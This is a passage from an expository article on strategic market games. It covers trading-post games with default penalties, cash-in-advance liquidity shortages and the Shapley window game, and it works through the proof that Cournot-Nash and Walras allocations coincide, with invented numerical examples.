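In equilibrium almost nobody finishes with a positive balance, because a trader with paper left over could have bid it for something she wanted without changing the price. So $d(t) \le 0$ for almost every trader. Since $d$ also has integral zero, it must be zero almost everywhere, so almost nobody has an overdraft either. Each trader's bundle therefore lies within her budget. She likes it at least as well as any other bundle in her budget set, since she could have had any of them without a penalty. The posts distribute exactly what traders offered, so the markets clear, and the result is a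 Walras equilibrium.

The argument requires that a trader with money left over always wants something more. The assumptions allow traders to stop wanting more of a good, but only once they have more of it than they started with. So at positive prices, no trader can sell what she owns and afford as much of every good as she wants. The other assumptions are that utility is continuous, concave and never decreasing in any good, and varies measurably across traders.

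For the converse, we need the shadow price of income, which is the amount of utility that a trader would gain from one more unit of money to spend. Call it $\lambda^*(t)$. With concave utility, the Kuhn-Tucker theorem, a standard result on maximising under constraints, implies that her Walras bundle $x^*(t)$ maximises

$$u_t(x) - \lambda^*(t)\bigl(p\cdot x - p\cdot w(t)\bigr)$$

over all bundles, including those she can't afford. If her penalty is at least $\lambda^*(t)$, the utility she could gain by overspending is no greater than the penalty she would suffer. To reproduce the Walras equilibrium under sell-all, each trader offers everything she owns and bids $p_j x_j^*(t)$ for good $j$. Total bids for that good are then $p_j$ times the total supply, and the trading post arrives at the price $p_j$.

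The shadow price depends on the scale of prices, because doubling all prices halves what a unit of money can buy. Dubey and Shapley therefore fix the total value of all holdings at $B$. For each trader, they take the highest shadow price across all competitive equilibria with that total. If this number is finite for almost every trader, they call the economy "competitively bounded", and penalties at this level support all of its competitive equilibria at once. In their example with 100 and 1,000 units per period, traders have logarithmic utility and the first period's price is 1. The shadow prices are 1/100 and 1/1,000, so the richer traders need only a tenth of the penalty that the poorer traders need.

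Economists can also use a game of this kind to prove that a Walras equilibrium exists. *From Nash to Walras via Shapley-Shubik* (2003) derives existence directly from Nash's theorem using a variant of the trading-post game, without the fictitious price-setting player found in some other proofs.

### Mild penalties and high prices

If every active equilibrium is competitive whatever the penalties are, the price level must be what deters default when the penalties are mild, as an invented example shows. Half the traders hold one unit of good X each, and the other half hold one unit of good Y each. Everyone has utility $\ln x + \ln y$, the rules are sell-all, and each unit of overdraft reduces a trader's utility by one.

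An X-holder earns $p_X$ from selling her unit. If she spends $S$ in total, she divides it equally between the goods, and one more unit of spending adds $2/S$ to her utility. When she spends exactly what she earns, $S = p_X$ and the added utility is $2/p_X$. Default is therefore unprofitable only if $2/p_X \le 1$, or $p_X \ge 2$. Similarly, default is unprofitable for a Y-holder only if $p_Y \ge 2$.

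Suppose everyone expects both prices to be 1. A trader who stays within her budget would get half a unit of each good, with utility −1.386. If she spends 2 instead, she expects a whole unit of each, with utility 0, and a penalty of 1 for her overdraft. Her net payoff would be −1, which is better, so everyone bids 1 for each good. Because there is only half a unit of each good per trader, these bids raise both prices to 2. Everyone expected to default, but at these prices they each earn 2, repay in full, and end up with half a unit of each good.

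Any common price above 2 also gives an equilibrium with the same allocation. If the penalty were only 0.01, prices would have to be at least 200. Prices can rise this far because the paper money has no value of its own and traders can create as much of it as they like.

Higher prices cannot always make up for mild penalties, though. Suppose the traders' holdings in the example instead range evenly from almost nothing to one unit, and the penalty remains 1 for everyone. A trader with $w$ units of X then has a shadow price of $2/(p_X w)$, which exceeds 1 if $w$ is less than $2/p_X$. However high the price, a group of positive size is poor enough to overspend. The theorem rules out an active equilibrium with default, so this game has no active equilibrium, even though the economy has a Walras equilibrium.

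In their theorem, Dubey and Shubik solve this problem by tailoring each trader's penalty to her own shadow price. In this example, a trader with a tenth of another's holdings needs ten times the penalty per unit. Whoever sets the penalties must therefore know what each trader owns and how much she values income, which is far more information than the trading posts require.

### A fixed supply of paper

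Dubey and Shubik also study what happens if traders can't create their own money. A bank issues a fixed amount $M$, and traders bid for it with IOUs that they must redeem after trade. If the IOUs add up to $u$, the bank charges an interest rate $\sigma$ given by $1 + \sigma = u/M$. At a positive rate, traders owe the bank more money than exists, so some must default. Dubey and Shubik therefore describe $\sigma$ as a "loss reserve premium" to cover bankruptcy.

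The fixed supply limits how far prices can rise, so the size of the penalties now matters. Dubey and Shubik show that if penalties are at least as high as the shadow prices at some competitive equilibrium whose total value is $M$, the game has an equilibrium with the same allocation and a zero interest rate. If penalties are too low, the interest rate is positive, and the outcome is competitive only when multiplying every penalty by $1+\sigma$ gives the shadow prices of a competitive equilibrium.

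The traders with one unit of X or Y also illustrate this. Suppose the bank issues one unit of money per trader, so that both prices are 1 and the shadow price of income is 2. If everyone's penalty is 1, each trader promises to repay 2 for the one unit of money she receives, earns 1, and defaults on the other 1. The interest rate is 100 percent, but the allocation of goods is still competitive because all traders overspend in the same proportion.

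If the penalty rises to 2 for Y-holders and stays at 1 for X-holders, both prices are still 1, but the interest rate falls to 50 percent. The X-holders again promise 2 and default on half of it. The Y-holders promise 1 and repay in full. The X-holders get two thirds of a unit of each good and the Y-holders only one third, although their holdings were worth the same, because the X-holders face a smaller penalty for default. If traders could create their own money, the same penalties would lead to prices of at least 2 and an equal division.

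### Paying in advance

Cash-in-advance removes the possibility of default. Money is now a good that traders value and hold from the start, and trader $t$, who has $m(t)$ of it, must keep her bids within

$$\sum_j b_j(t) \le m(t).$$

She receives the proceeds of her sales after the market closes, when it is too late to spend them. Dubey and Shapley's abstract also lists results linking Nash and competitive equilibrium for this game, but the connection is looser. Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (1993), in *Repeated trade and the velocity of money*, cite Dubey and Shapley for the point that too little money, or poorly distributed money, can prevent traders from making the trades they want at market prices. They also note that traders in Dubey and Shapley's equilibria may spend all their money.

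Shubik (1986), in *Enough Commodity Money and the Selection of a Unique Competitive Equilibrium*, observes that when traders pay for all purchases in cash, one can say precisely what "enough money" means. Under buy and sell, a trader can reach her Walras bundle $x^*(t)$ if

$$\sum_j p_j\max[0,\; x_j^*(t) - w_j(t)] \le m(t),$$

where the sum runs over the goods other than money. The left side is the cost of everything that she buys beyond what she already has. If this holds for almost every trader, the Walras allocation is a Nash equilibrium allocation. Each trader has the best bundle in her whole budget set, so nothing else that she could reach with her cash is better. Under sell-all, she also has to buy back what she keeps, and she needs $\sum_j p_j x_j^*(t)$ in cash.

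Conversely, if almost every trader in an active equilibrium has cash left over after her bids, and utility is concave, then the allocation is Walrasian. If a trader preferred some other bundle in her budget set, a small step towards it from her present bundle would also be an improvement, and her spare cash would let her take it. Dubey and colleagues report a more general result from 1980, which covers any equilibrium in which each agent is "fully liquid", meaning that she could still obtain all nearby trades at the market prices. The 1980 result does not establish when agents will be liquid, which under cash-in-advance depends on how much money they start with.

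An economy with several Walras equilibria may have enough cash for one and too little for another, since prices and the amounts people want to buy can differ between equilibria.

### Half the money, a third of the goods

A second invented example shows what a shortage of cash does to a market. Half the traders hold one unit of good A each, and the other half hold one unit of good B each. Everyone also has $m$ units of money, and utility is $\ln a + \ln b$ plus the money held at the end. Trade follows the buy-and-sell rules.

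Both goods cost 2 in the Walras equilibrium. At a price $p$ everyone wants $1/p$ units of each good, so total demand equals total supply when $2/p = 1$. An A-holder sells half her unit for one unit of money and buys half a unit of B for the same amount. She ends up with as much money as she started with, so this is an equilibrium for any positive $m$.

In the game, she has to pay for B before she is paid for A. Suppose she offers $q$ units of A and bids $b$ for B. Her utility is

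$$\ln(1 - q) + \ln(b/p) + m - b + pq.$$

The best offer satisfies $1/(1-q) = p$, so $q = 1 - 1/p$. The best bid is $b = 1$ if she has that much money, and otherwise all her money. B-holders face the same problem with the goods reversed.

If $m \ge 1$, bids are 1 and the price is $1/q$. Together with $q = 1 - 1/p$ this gives $p = 2$ and $q = 1/2$, as in the Walras equilibrium. If $m < 1$, bids are $m$ and the price is $m/q$, which gives

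$$p = 1 + m, \qquad q = \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

| Money per trader | Price of each good | Share of holding sold | Own good and other good at the end | Utility from goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1/5 | 4/5 and 1/5 | −1.833 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 | −1.504 |
| 1 or more | 2.00 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1.386 |

With half a unit of money each, traders sell only a third of their holdings. An A-holder and a B-holder would both gain by swapping another sixth of a unit, but neither has the cash to buy it. A unit of cash spent on B adds 2 to an A-holder's utility, whereas a unit received after trading adds only 1, and she cannot use that later money to buy more B.

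At the price of 1.50, the best bundle she can afford is two thirds of a unit of each good and no money, which gives her a utility of −0.811. The best bundle she can reach through the market gives her −1.004. She takes the price as given and optimizes correctly in both cases, so price-taking alone doesn't lead to a Walras allocation. *How large should you be in a market?* lists three requirements for market games to match competitive equilibrium: enough money, no bankruptcy in equilibrium, and traders whose influence on prices vanishes.

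Prices do not fall far enough for the available money to be sufficient, because sellers withdraw from the market first. If both goods cost 1, half a unit of money would buy the half unit that each trader wants. But people value money for its own sake, and at a price of 1 an A-holder would rather keep her whole unit of A than sell any of it. Paper money in the pay-later game has no such value, so the price level can adjust freely there.

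### When traders must sell everything

Under sell-all, traders cannot withhold goods when prices fall. With $m = 1/2$, each trader in the example sells her whole unit and spends a quarter of a unit of money on each good. Both prices are 1/2, and everyone ends up with half a unit of each good and half a unit of money. This is the Walras allocation, even though each trader would need two units of money to support the Walras price of 2. The liquidity condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a Walras allocation.

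This result depends on everyone having the same amount of money. If the A-holders instead have half a unit each and the B-holders one and a half, the Walras price is still 2 and everyone's Walras share of the goods is still one half. Everyone still spends all her cash, but both prices are now 1. The A-holders get a quarter of a unit of each good and the B-holders three quarters. After the market closes, everyone has one unit of money. The A-holders have gained half a unit of money in exchange for a quarter of a unit of each good. They would gladly reverse that trade at the Walras price, but they had too little cash while the market was open.

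The calculation for buy or sell is the same as for buy-and-sell, because in that equilibrium each trader only sells the good she owns and only buys the other.

### Using the same money again

One solution to a shortage of cash is to let traders spend their receipts. Suppose that the market with $m = 1/2$ opens twice before anyone consumes anything. In each round, an A-holder sells a quarter of a unit of A at a price of 2 and uses her half unit of money to buy a quarter of a unit of B. The money she earns in the first round pays for her purchase in the second. After two rounds, she has half a unit of each good and half a unit of money, which is the Walras allocation. If each trader had only a tenth of a unit of money, ten rounds would be enough.

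Dubey and colleagues prove a general version of this. They allow any of a wide range of market rules that let traders abstain and turn any good into any other through some chain of exchanges. They also assume that, for every pair of goods, a group of traders of positive size holds one of them and that the extra utility its members get from more of the other never falls towards zero. Then, with enough rounds, every equilibrium that meets a condition on closed markets gives an approximately competitive allocation. This means that, at some common prices, nearly all traders are within or close to their budgets, and each does at least as well as with a slightly shrunken version of her best affordable bundle. Conversely, under one further assumption about the market rules, traders can reach any competitive allocation exactly in finitely many rounds.

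All these rounds take place within a single period of consumption, which is reasonable where people can trade many times before they need the goods, as on a stock exchange. It is less so for a farmer who must buy seed months before she can sell a harvest and would be better served by credit.

Traders could also manage with less cash if they could exchange goods directly. In the example, a trading post for exchanging A and B directly would let each A-holder swap half a unit with a B-holder, and nobody would need money. *A Strategic Market Game* extends the usual model by providing a post for every pair of goods. With $m$ goods, including the one that serves as money, this increases the number of posts from $m - 1$ to $m(m-1)/2$. The paper proves that an equilibrium with active trade at every post exists if each good has at least two traders who are well supplied with it and at least two who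 want more of it. But Sorin points out that when these posts operate independently, their prices need not be consistent. A trader might then get more of good C by exchanging her A for B and then B for C than by exchanging A for C directly.

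## How does the Shapley window game set all prices at once?

*A Strategic Market Game with Complete Markets* (Amir, Sahi and colleagues, 1990) shows that separate trading posts for each pair of goods can have inconsistent prices even in equilibrium when traders' holdings are skewed. Shapley had informally proposed an alternative in which traders can still offer any good for any other, but one clearing house collects all the offers and gives each good a single price. The exchange rate between goods A and C then always equals the rate between A and B multiplied by the rate between B and C. *The Non-Cooperative Equilibria of a Trading Economy with Complete Markets* (Sahi and Yao, 1989) analyzes this game, now called the Shapley window game, for finitely many traders. Codognato and Ghosal extended it to a continuum of traders in *Cournot-Nash equilibria in limit exchange economies with complete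 markets and consistent prices* and found that some deviations no longer had a definite payoff.

### Offers and clearing prices

A bid by trader $t$ is a table of amounts $b_{ij}(t) \ge 0$, where $b_{ij}(t)$ is how much of good $i$ she offers in exchange for good $j$. She can't offer more of a good than she holds, so

$$\sum_j b_{ij}(t) \le w_i(t) \quad\text{for every good } i.$$

She may even offer a good for itself, but she gets the same amount back and no price changes. Adding up everyone's offers gives the aggregate bid matrix, whose entries are $\bar b_{ij} = \int_T b_{ij}(t)\,d\mu$. The clearing house then looks for positive prices that satisfy

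$$\sum_i p_i \bar b_{ij} = p_j \sum_i \bar b_{ji} \quad\text{for every good } j.$$

The left side is the value of everything that traders offer for good $j$, and the right side is the value of all the good $j$ on offer. At these prices there is exactly enough of good $j$ to pay everyone who asked for it. Trader $t$ ends up with

$$x_j(t) = w_j(t) - \sum_i b_{ji}(t) + \sum_i b_{ij}(t)\,\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

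units of good $j$, which is what she held, minus what she gave up, plus what her other goods bought.

Multiplying this formula by $p_j$ and adding over all goods cancels the offers and leaves $p\cdot x(t) = p\cdot w(t)$, so her final bundle is worth exactly as much as her initial holdings, whatever she bids. Because traders pay directly with the goods they have, the game needs no penalty for default and nobody needs cash in advance. Sahi and Yao suggest that such a clearing system provides the financing of transactions that general equilibrium theory leaves implicit.

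Suppose there are three goods, and traders offer a total of 2 units of good 1 for good 2, 1 unit of good 2 for good 3, and 4 units of good 3 for good 1. The clearing equations are

$$4p_3 = 2p_1, \qquad 2p_1 = p_2, \qquad p_2 = 4p_3,$$

so the prices are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1. The traders who gave up 2 units of good 1 receive the one unit of good 2, its former owners receive the 4 units of good 3, and the owners of good 3 receive the 2 units of good 1. No two groups could have made a deal by themselves, since none of them wants what its own customers have to offer. With a separate post for each pair of goods, every post would have offers on one side only and no trade would take place.

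The rate between two goods can also differ from the one that a post for only those goods would set. Suppose traders also offer 1 unit of good 2 for good 1. A post for goods 1 and 2 would exchange 2 units of good 1 for 1 unit of good 2, so good 2 would be worth twice as much as good 1. In the window game, the equation for good 2 becomes $2p_1 = 2p_2$, so the two goods have the same price, and good 3 is worth a quarter as much as either. The 2 units of good 1 buy 2 units of good 2, including the unit whose owners asked for good 3.

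### When the offers determine the prices

The clearing equations may have one solution, many, or none, depending on which entries of the aggregate bid matrix are positive. The matrix is irreducible if a chain of positive bids leads from every good to every other. Entry $ij$ of $\bar B^k$ is positive exactly when some chain of $k$ positive bids leads from $i$ to $j$, so irreducibility means that for each pair $i \ne j$ this entry is positive for some power $k$. The three-good cycle is irreducible even though only three of its six possible exchanges have any offers.

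| Pattern of total offers | Positive clearing prices |
|---|---|
| Chains of offers lead from every good to every other | Unique, up to scale |
| Goods fall into separate groups, with chains linking all goods inside each group and no offers between groups | Many, because the price level of each group can vary freely |
| Some offers lead from one good to another, and no chain leads back | None |

Sahi and Yao prove that clearing prices are unique up to scale if and only if the matrix is irreducible. They use standard results on non-negative matrices and Markov chains, but an elementary argument shows why chains of offers make prices unique. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ both clear the market. Rescale $q$ so that no good costs more under $q$ than under $p$, and at least one good, $j$, costs the same. The supply of good $j$ then has the same value at both sets of prices, so the goods that traders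 offer for it must also have the same total value at both. Since none of these goods costs more under $q$, each must cost the same. The same argument applies to the goods that traders offer for these, and so on. If every good has a chain leading to $j$, then every good costs the same under $p$ and $q$.

Positive prices may fail to exist because the clearing equations, added over any group of goods, require the value leaving the group to equal the value coming in. If the owners of good 3 withdraw from the three-good cycle, traders still offer 2 units of good 1, but nobody offers anything for it. The equation for good 1 becomes $0 = 2p_1$, which no positive price satisfies.

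When the matrix is irreducible, one can calculate the prices directly. Write minus the total offers in a table, and add each row's total to its diagonal entry. For the three-good cycle this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -4 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Sahi and Yao show that the cofactors of the first column are clearing prices. Each cofactor is the signed determinant of the smaller table left after deleting that column and one row. Here the cofactors are 4, 8 and 2, again in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1. The formula uses only the total offers, as the earlier argument about negligible traders requires.

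### Two pairs of goods with no price between them

An invented economy with four goods shows what goes wrong in a continuum when the matrix is not irreducible. The economy has four groups of traders, each of size 1, and each member of group $i$ holds one unit of good $i$. Groups 1 and 2 care mainly about the first two goods and have utility $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2 + 0.1(x_3 + x_4)$. Groups 3 and 4 care mainly about the last two and have utility $\ln x_3 + \ln x_4 + 0.1(x_1 + x_2)$.

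Suppose each trader offers half her unit for the other good in her pair. The positive totals are then $\bar b_{12} = \bar b_{21} = \bar b_{34} = \bar b_{43} = \tfrac12$, and the clearing equations require only that $p_1 = p_2$ and $p_3 = p_4$. We can set the first two prices to 1 and the other two to any positive number $c$. Everyone gets half a unit of each good in her pair whatever $c$ is. A trader in group 1 therefore has a utility of −1.386.

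Suppose she keeps 0.1 units of good 1, offers 0.1 units for good 2, and the remaining 0.8 for good 3. She has measure zero, so the totals stay the same and $c$ can still be any positive number. At $c = 1$ she receives 0.8 units of good 3, and her utility falls to −4.53. At $c = 0.01$ she receives 80 units, and her utility rises to 3.39. The rules don't select a value of $c$, so her deviation has no definite payoff, and one cannot say whether the original offers form a Nash equilibrium.

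Codognato and Ghosal identified this indeterminacy. The argument that a trader in a continuum cannot move prices relies on the formula giving a single price for the totals. In this economy the totals are well defined, but the formula gives infinitely many prices.

The problem doesn't arise with finitely many traders. If the total offer of good 1 for good 3 is zero, then every trader's offer is zero, and nobody's bundle depends on $c$. Sahi and Yao note that in their finite game the choice among clearing prices never affects anyone's final holdings. If one trader offers good 1 for good 3, the total becomes positive. Value now leaves the first pair of goods and none comes back, so no clearing prices exist. Sahi and Yao's rules then return everyone's original holdings, so the trader's payoff is definite even though her offer has stopped all trade.

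A trader who held both goods could keep the market open by making offers in both directions. Suppose she offers 0.2 units of good 1 for good 3 and 0.1 units of good 3 for good 1. If no one else trades between the pairs, the clearing prices must satisfy $0.2\,p_1 = 0.1\,p_3$. At these prices she receives 0.2 units of good 1 and 0.1 units of good 3, the same amounts she offered, so she has traded only with herself.

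In the continuum, a total of zero means only that almost every trader offers nothing. A single trader can still make an offer without changing the total, and her payoff then depends on a price that the other traders' offers don't determine. Sahi and Yao observe that with finitely many traders, a trader's bid affects her own bundle only through prices, because the other traders receive what the prices entitle them to and she gets whatever is left. In a continuum, by contrast, her bid affects her bundle without affecting prices.

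### Admitting only linked markets

Codognato and Ghosal solve the problem by allowing a profile to be an equilibrium only if its aggregate bid matrix is irreducible. One trader's deviation does not change this matrix, so prices stay the same. Every such deviation therefore has a definite payoff, as ordinary Nash equilibrium requires. Busetto and colleagues stated the same property in 2008 for the small traders in a mixed economy.

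The game still needs an outcome for profiles without unique prices. In the 2008 paper, trade goes ahead only if clearing prices exist and are unique up to scale. Otherwise, all traders keep their holdings. Busetto and colleagues retain this convention in a 2026 paper, setting the price vector to zero if the matrix is not irreducible. This convention cancels more trade than Sahi and Yao's rules do. In the four-good economy, it cancels the exchanges within each pair, which Sahi and Yao's rules would allow because no one's bundle depends on $c$.

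If all traders are negligible, the convention never applies when one of them considers deviating from an irreducible profile, because she can't break a chain of offers. A large trader may be able to break one. If one person supplied all of good 2 in the three-good cycle, her withdrawal would leave the market without clearing prices, so the rules must specify what she would get.

Cancelling trade whenever the matrix is not irreducible would not be enough without the restriction on equilibria. In a continuum, no single trader can change the matrix, so if trade were cancelled, she would keep her holdings whatever she did. Every profile whose matrix is not irreducible would therefore be a Nash equilibrium, including one where nobody makes an offer and one where half the traders make offers that nobody answers. These equilibria generally do not produce Walras allocations, so an equivalence theorem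 has to exclude them.

The restriction can also exclude a perfectly competitive outcome, as it does in the four-good economy. At prices $(1, 1, c, c)$, a trader in group 1 who buys half a unit of each of the first two goods gets 2 units of utility from her last unit of spending. Spending it on good 3 would give her only $0.1/c$, so she doesn't want any if $c \ge 0.05$. By the same calculation, groups 3 and 4 don't want goods 1 or 2 if $c \le 20$. For any $c$ between these limits, trading only within the pairs is a Walras equilibrium. But any bids that produce this allocation leave the two pairs of goods unconnected, so the allocation doesn't count as Cournot-Nash. Codognato and Ghosal avoid such cases in their theorem by assuming that traders' holdings and tastes link all the goods, a condition they call a net.

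### Who opens a closed market?

Like the trading posts, the window game has a no-trade equilibrium, whether there are finitely many traders or a continuum. In *A Difficulty in Characterising Mixed Nash Equilibria in a Strategic Market Game*, Bailey, Kozlovskaya and Ray (2025) consider a lone trader at an empty post where people exchange one good for money. If she sends some of both, she gets them back, and if she sends only one, she loses it. A window game with finitely many traders returns a one-sided offer, but she still gains nothing by making one.

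The two settings differ more sharply when a market has offers on only one side. Suppose traders offer 2 units of good 1 for good 2, but nobody offers good 2. In a finite market, a trader who offers any positive amount of good 2 receives both units of good 1. As Bailey and colleagues show for the trading post, she has no best offer, because she could halve any offer and still receive both units. A one-sided market therefore can't be an equilibrium with finitely many traders. In a continuum, a single trader has no weight, so she can't manipulate prices, and for the same reason her offer of good 2 leaves the total at zero and the market stays closed.

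Excluding closed markets would be easier to defend if they disappeared under a small disturbance. In their existence proof, Sahi and Yao imagine an outside agency that offers a small amount $\varepsilon$ of every good for every other. The matrix is then always irreducible, so clearing prices exist and are unique up to scale even if no trader makes an offer. In that case the clearing equations reduce to

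$$\sum_i p_i\,\varepsilon = p_j\, l\,\varepsilon,$$

where $l$ is the number of goods. Every price must therefore equal the average price, so all goods trade one for one. In the four-good economy, a trader in group 1 would immediately exchange half her unit for good 2. Staying at home is no longer an equilibrium there, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Sahi and Yao then let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero and show that their finite game has an active equilibrium, which is their term for one with an irreducible matrix. They assume that at least two traders own some of every good, have smooth utility functions, and would never exchange their initial holdings for a bundle that lacks any of the goods. For markets with a continuum of small traders, Busetto and colleagues replace this assumption with a variant of Codognato and Ghosal's net, which requires the small traders' tastes to link all the goods.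 This condition guarantees that the limiting matrix is irreducible as the agency's offers vanish, so an active equilibrium does not depend on those offers continuing.

In the four-good economy, trade within the pairs passes the same test, although it fails the irreducibility requirement. If each trader offers half a unit within her pair and the agency adds its $\varepsilon$ to every entry, the clearing equations give $c = 1$. At that price nobody wants to trade between the pairs, so the offers are an equilibrium for every positive $\varepsilon$. They stay the same as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, although the limiting matrix is no longer irreducible. A different set of small outside offers could give a different $c$. Outside offers could therefore justify excluding the empty market in this example, but not excluding trade within the pairs.

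A sceptic can also object that the agency does the coordinating. It makes offers for every pair of goods whatever the traders do, and its offers are small but have positive size, unlike those of any single trader in the continuum. The agency resembles a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell. Excluding empty markets is reasonable when describing an exchange that has such dealers, but less reasonable when asking whether traders would create the exchange themselves.

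Traders could also open a market themselves if enough of them acted together. With two goods and nobody trading, 1 percent of the owners on each side could do this by offering some of their good for the other. A price would then exist, and everyone else could decide separately whether to trade at it. With more goods, the amount of coordination needed depends on the rules for cancelling trade. In the four-good economy, Sahi and Yao's rules would let 1 percent of groups 1 and 2 begin trading with each other. Under the later convention, these traders would get their goods back unless others linked goods 3 and 4 to the market at the same time. In the three-good cycle, owners of all three goods would have to begin together under either rule.

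Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one trader deviating alone, so we can't use it to predict whether such groups will form. If we consider only irreducible matrices, we assume these groups have already formed. That is reasonable for studying whether negligible traders take prices as given in a working market, but it doesn't explain how the market opened.

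## How do Codognato and Ghosal prove that the two sets of allocations coincide?

Codognato and Ghosal prove that in an atomless exchange economy whose goods form a net, an allocation is a Cournot-Nash allocation of the window game exactly when it is a Walras allocation. Both directions of the proof use bids in which a trader divides each of her goods in the same proportions among the goods she wants. Only the direction from Walras to Cournot-Nash requires the net. Without it, a Walras allocation may not correspond to any equilibrium of the game.

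Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2018) say in *Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders and a Strongly Connected Set* that the theorem extends some of Dubey and Shapley's results for other market games to the window game.

### What the assumptions do

Apart from the net, the standard assumptions in this line of work concern holdings and utility functions.

| Assumption | Its role |
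|---|---|
| Each trader holds a positive amount of at least one good, and the total of every good is positive | Gives each trader an income to divide and gives every good a source of supply |
| Utility is continuous | Ensures that a best affordable bundle exists when all prices are positive |
| Utility is strongly monotone: more of any good makes a trader better off | Makes all Walras prices positive and ensures that traders spend their whole income |
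| Utility is quasi-concave: a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two | Makes each trader's set of best bundles convex, which some existence proofs need |
| Utility varies measurably across traders | Allows a choice of one best bundle for each trader such that the choices have a total |

Monotonicity is particularly important in the window game. It ensures that no Walras price is zero, because every trader would want unlimited amounts of a free good. It also ensures that traders want to spend all their income, which they must do in the game because each trader's final bundle is worth exactly as much as her holdings. Without monotonicity, a trader who had enough of everything could stop below her budget line in a Walras allocation but not in the window game.

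The equivalence proof relies little on the continuity, quasi-concavity and measurability of utility, which matter more for showing that equilibria exist.

### How to reach any bundle on the budget line

Suppose a trader with holdings $w$ faces prices $p$ and wants a bundle $z$ that costs exactly her income, $p\cdot z = p\cdot w$. Let $s_j$ be the share of her income that she would spend on good $j$:

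$$s_j = \frac{p_j z_j}{p\cdot w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_j = s_j\,\frac{p\cdot w}{p_j}.$$

These shares are non-negative and add up to one. In their 2008 paper, Busetto and colleagues take the existence of such shares from a lemma by Codognato and Ghosal and turn them into bids:

$$b_{ij} = w_i s_j.$$

She offers the share $s_j$ of every good she owns in exchange for good $j$. Her offers of good $i$ add up to $w_i$, so she sends everything she has to market and the bids are permissible. The window game's formula then gives her

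$$x_j = w_j - w_j\sum_i s_i + \sum_i w_i s_j\,\frac{p_i}{p_j} = s_j\,\frac{p\cdot w}{p_j} = z_j.$$

The first two terms cancel because the shares add up to one, leaving the amount of good $j$ that a fraction $s_j$ of her income can buy.

For example, a trader with 6 units of good 1 and 2 units of good 2, at prices of 1 and 2, has an income of 10. She wants 4 units of good 1 and 3 units of good 2, which cost 4 and 6, so her spending shares are 0.4 and 0.6. Her bids are as follows.

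| | In exchange for good 1 | In exchange for good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good 1 offered | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Good 2 offered | 0.8 | 1.2 |

She gets back the 2.4 units of good 1 that she offered for itself and receives another 1.6 for her 0.8 units of good 2, so she ends up with 4 units of good 1. She also gets back 1.2 units of good 2 and receives another 1.8 for her 3.6 units of good 1, so she ends up with 3 units of good 2.

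She could achieve the same result with a simpler bid, by offering 2 units of good 1 for good 2 and keeping everything else. But the share formula works for any number of goods without anyone having to decide which good to trade for which. It also produces more offers between different goods than the simpler bid does, which helps when one wants to link the markets.

### From Cournot-Nash to Walras

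Take a Cournot-Nash equilibrium, whose aggregate bid matrix is irreducible by definition, and let $p$ be its clearing prices. Every trader's final bundle lies on her budget line. Suppose a trader could afford a bundle she likes better. If that bundle costs less than her income, she can add goods to it until it costs exactly her income, and by monotonicity she likes the larger bundle even more. So she prefers some bundle $z$ on her budget line to her final bundle.

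She can switch to the bids $b_{ij} = w_i s_j$ for the bundle $z$. Because she has measure zero, the switch does not change the aggregate matrix, so the matrix is still irreducible, the prices are still $p$, and she receives $z$. This deviation is profitable, which is impossible in equilibrium, so almost every trader must already have a best affordable bundle at $p$. The clearing house only redistributes what traders bring, so the bundles add up to the total holdings, and the allocation is Walrasian.

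Suppose the trader in the example has utility $2\ln x_1 + 3\ln x_2$. If she kept her 6 units of good 1 and 2 units of good 2, her utility would be 5.66. Her share bids raise it to 6.07, the highest utility on her budget line, because with this function she wants to spend two fifths of her income on good 1 and three fifths on good 2. A profile in which a group of such traders of positive size kept their holdings at these prices could not be an equilibrium.

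A shortage of cash blocked this step in the cash-in-advance game. In the window game a trader buys goods with other goods, so she can obtain every bundle on her budget line.

The argument does not require the other traders to be optimizing. Busetto and colleagues state this as a separate proposition in 2008. At any profile with an irreducible matrix, every best reply of a small trader gives her a bundle she would have demanded as a price-taker. If everyone else bid foolishly and the two goods ended up with equal prices, the trader in the example would have an income of 8. Her best replies would give her 3.2 units of good 1 and 4.8 of good 2, which is what a price-taker would choose at those prices.

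### From Walras to Cournot-Nash

Now start with a Walras equilibrium $(p^*, x^*)$ and look for bids that reproduce it. Each trader's spending shares are

$$s_j(t) = \frac{p^*_j x^*_j(t)}{p^*\cdot w(t)},$$

and her bids are $b_{ij}(t) = w_i(t)s_j(t)$. The allocation and the holdings are measurable, so the shares are too. The shares lie between zero and one, so no bid exceeds the trader's holding, and all the totals exist.

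Do these bids clear the markets at $p^*$? The value of everything offered for good $j$ is

$$\sum_i p^*_i\,\bar b_{ij} = \int_T s_j(t)\,p^*\cdot w(t)\,d\mu = p^*_j\int_T x^*_j(t)\,d\mu.$$

Each trader offers all she has, so the value of all the good $j$ on offer is $p^*_j\int_T w_j(t)\,d\mu$. This equals the value of the goods offered in exchange for good $j$, because traders consume all of good $j$ in $x^*$. So $p^*$ satisfies the clearing equations, and at these prices every trader receives her Walras bundle.

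A second group of traders completes the example. They are as numerous as the first and have the same utility function, but each holds 2 units of good 1 and 4 units of good 2. At prices of 1 and 2, their income is also 10, so they too want 4 units of good 1 and 3 of good 2. Together, one trader from each group holds 8 and 6 units and wants 8 and 6 units, so this is a Walras equilibrium. If each group has size 1, total offers are

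$$\bar b_{12} = 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8, \qquad \bar b_{21} = 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4.$$

The clearing equation $4.8\,p_1 = 2.4\,p_2$ makes good 2 twice as expensive as good 1, as required.

Finally, no trader wants to deviate, because a single trader cannot change the prices. Whatever she bids, her final bundle is worth exactly her income at $p^*$, and she already has the best such bundle. For example, a trader from the first group who offered 4 units of good 1 for good 2 would end up with 2 units of good 1 and 4 of good 2, and a utility of 5.55 instead of 6.07.

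However, the argument so far does not show that the profile's matrix is irreducible, and the profile counts as an equilibrium only if it is. To complete the proof, one has to show that the bids link all the goods.

### Which Walras allocations pass

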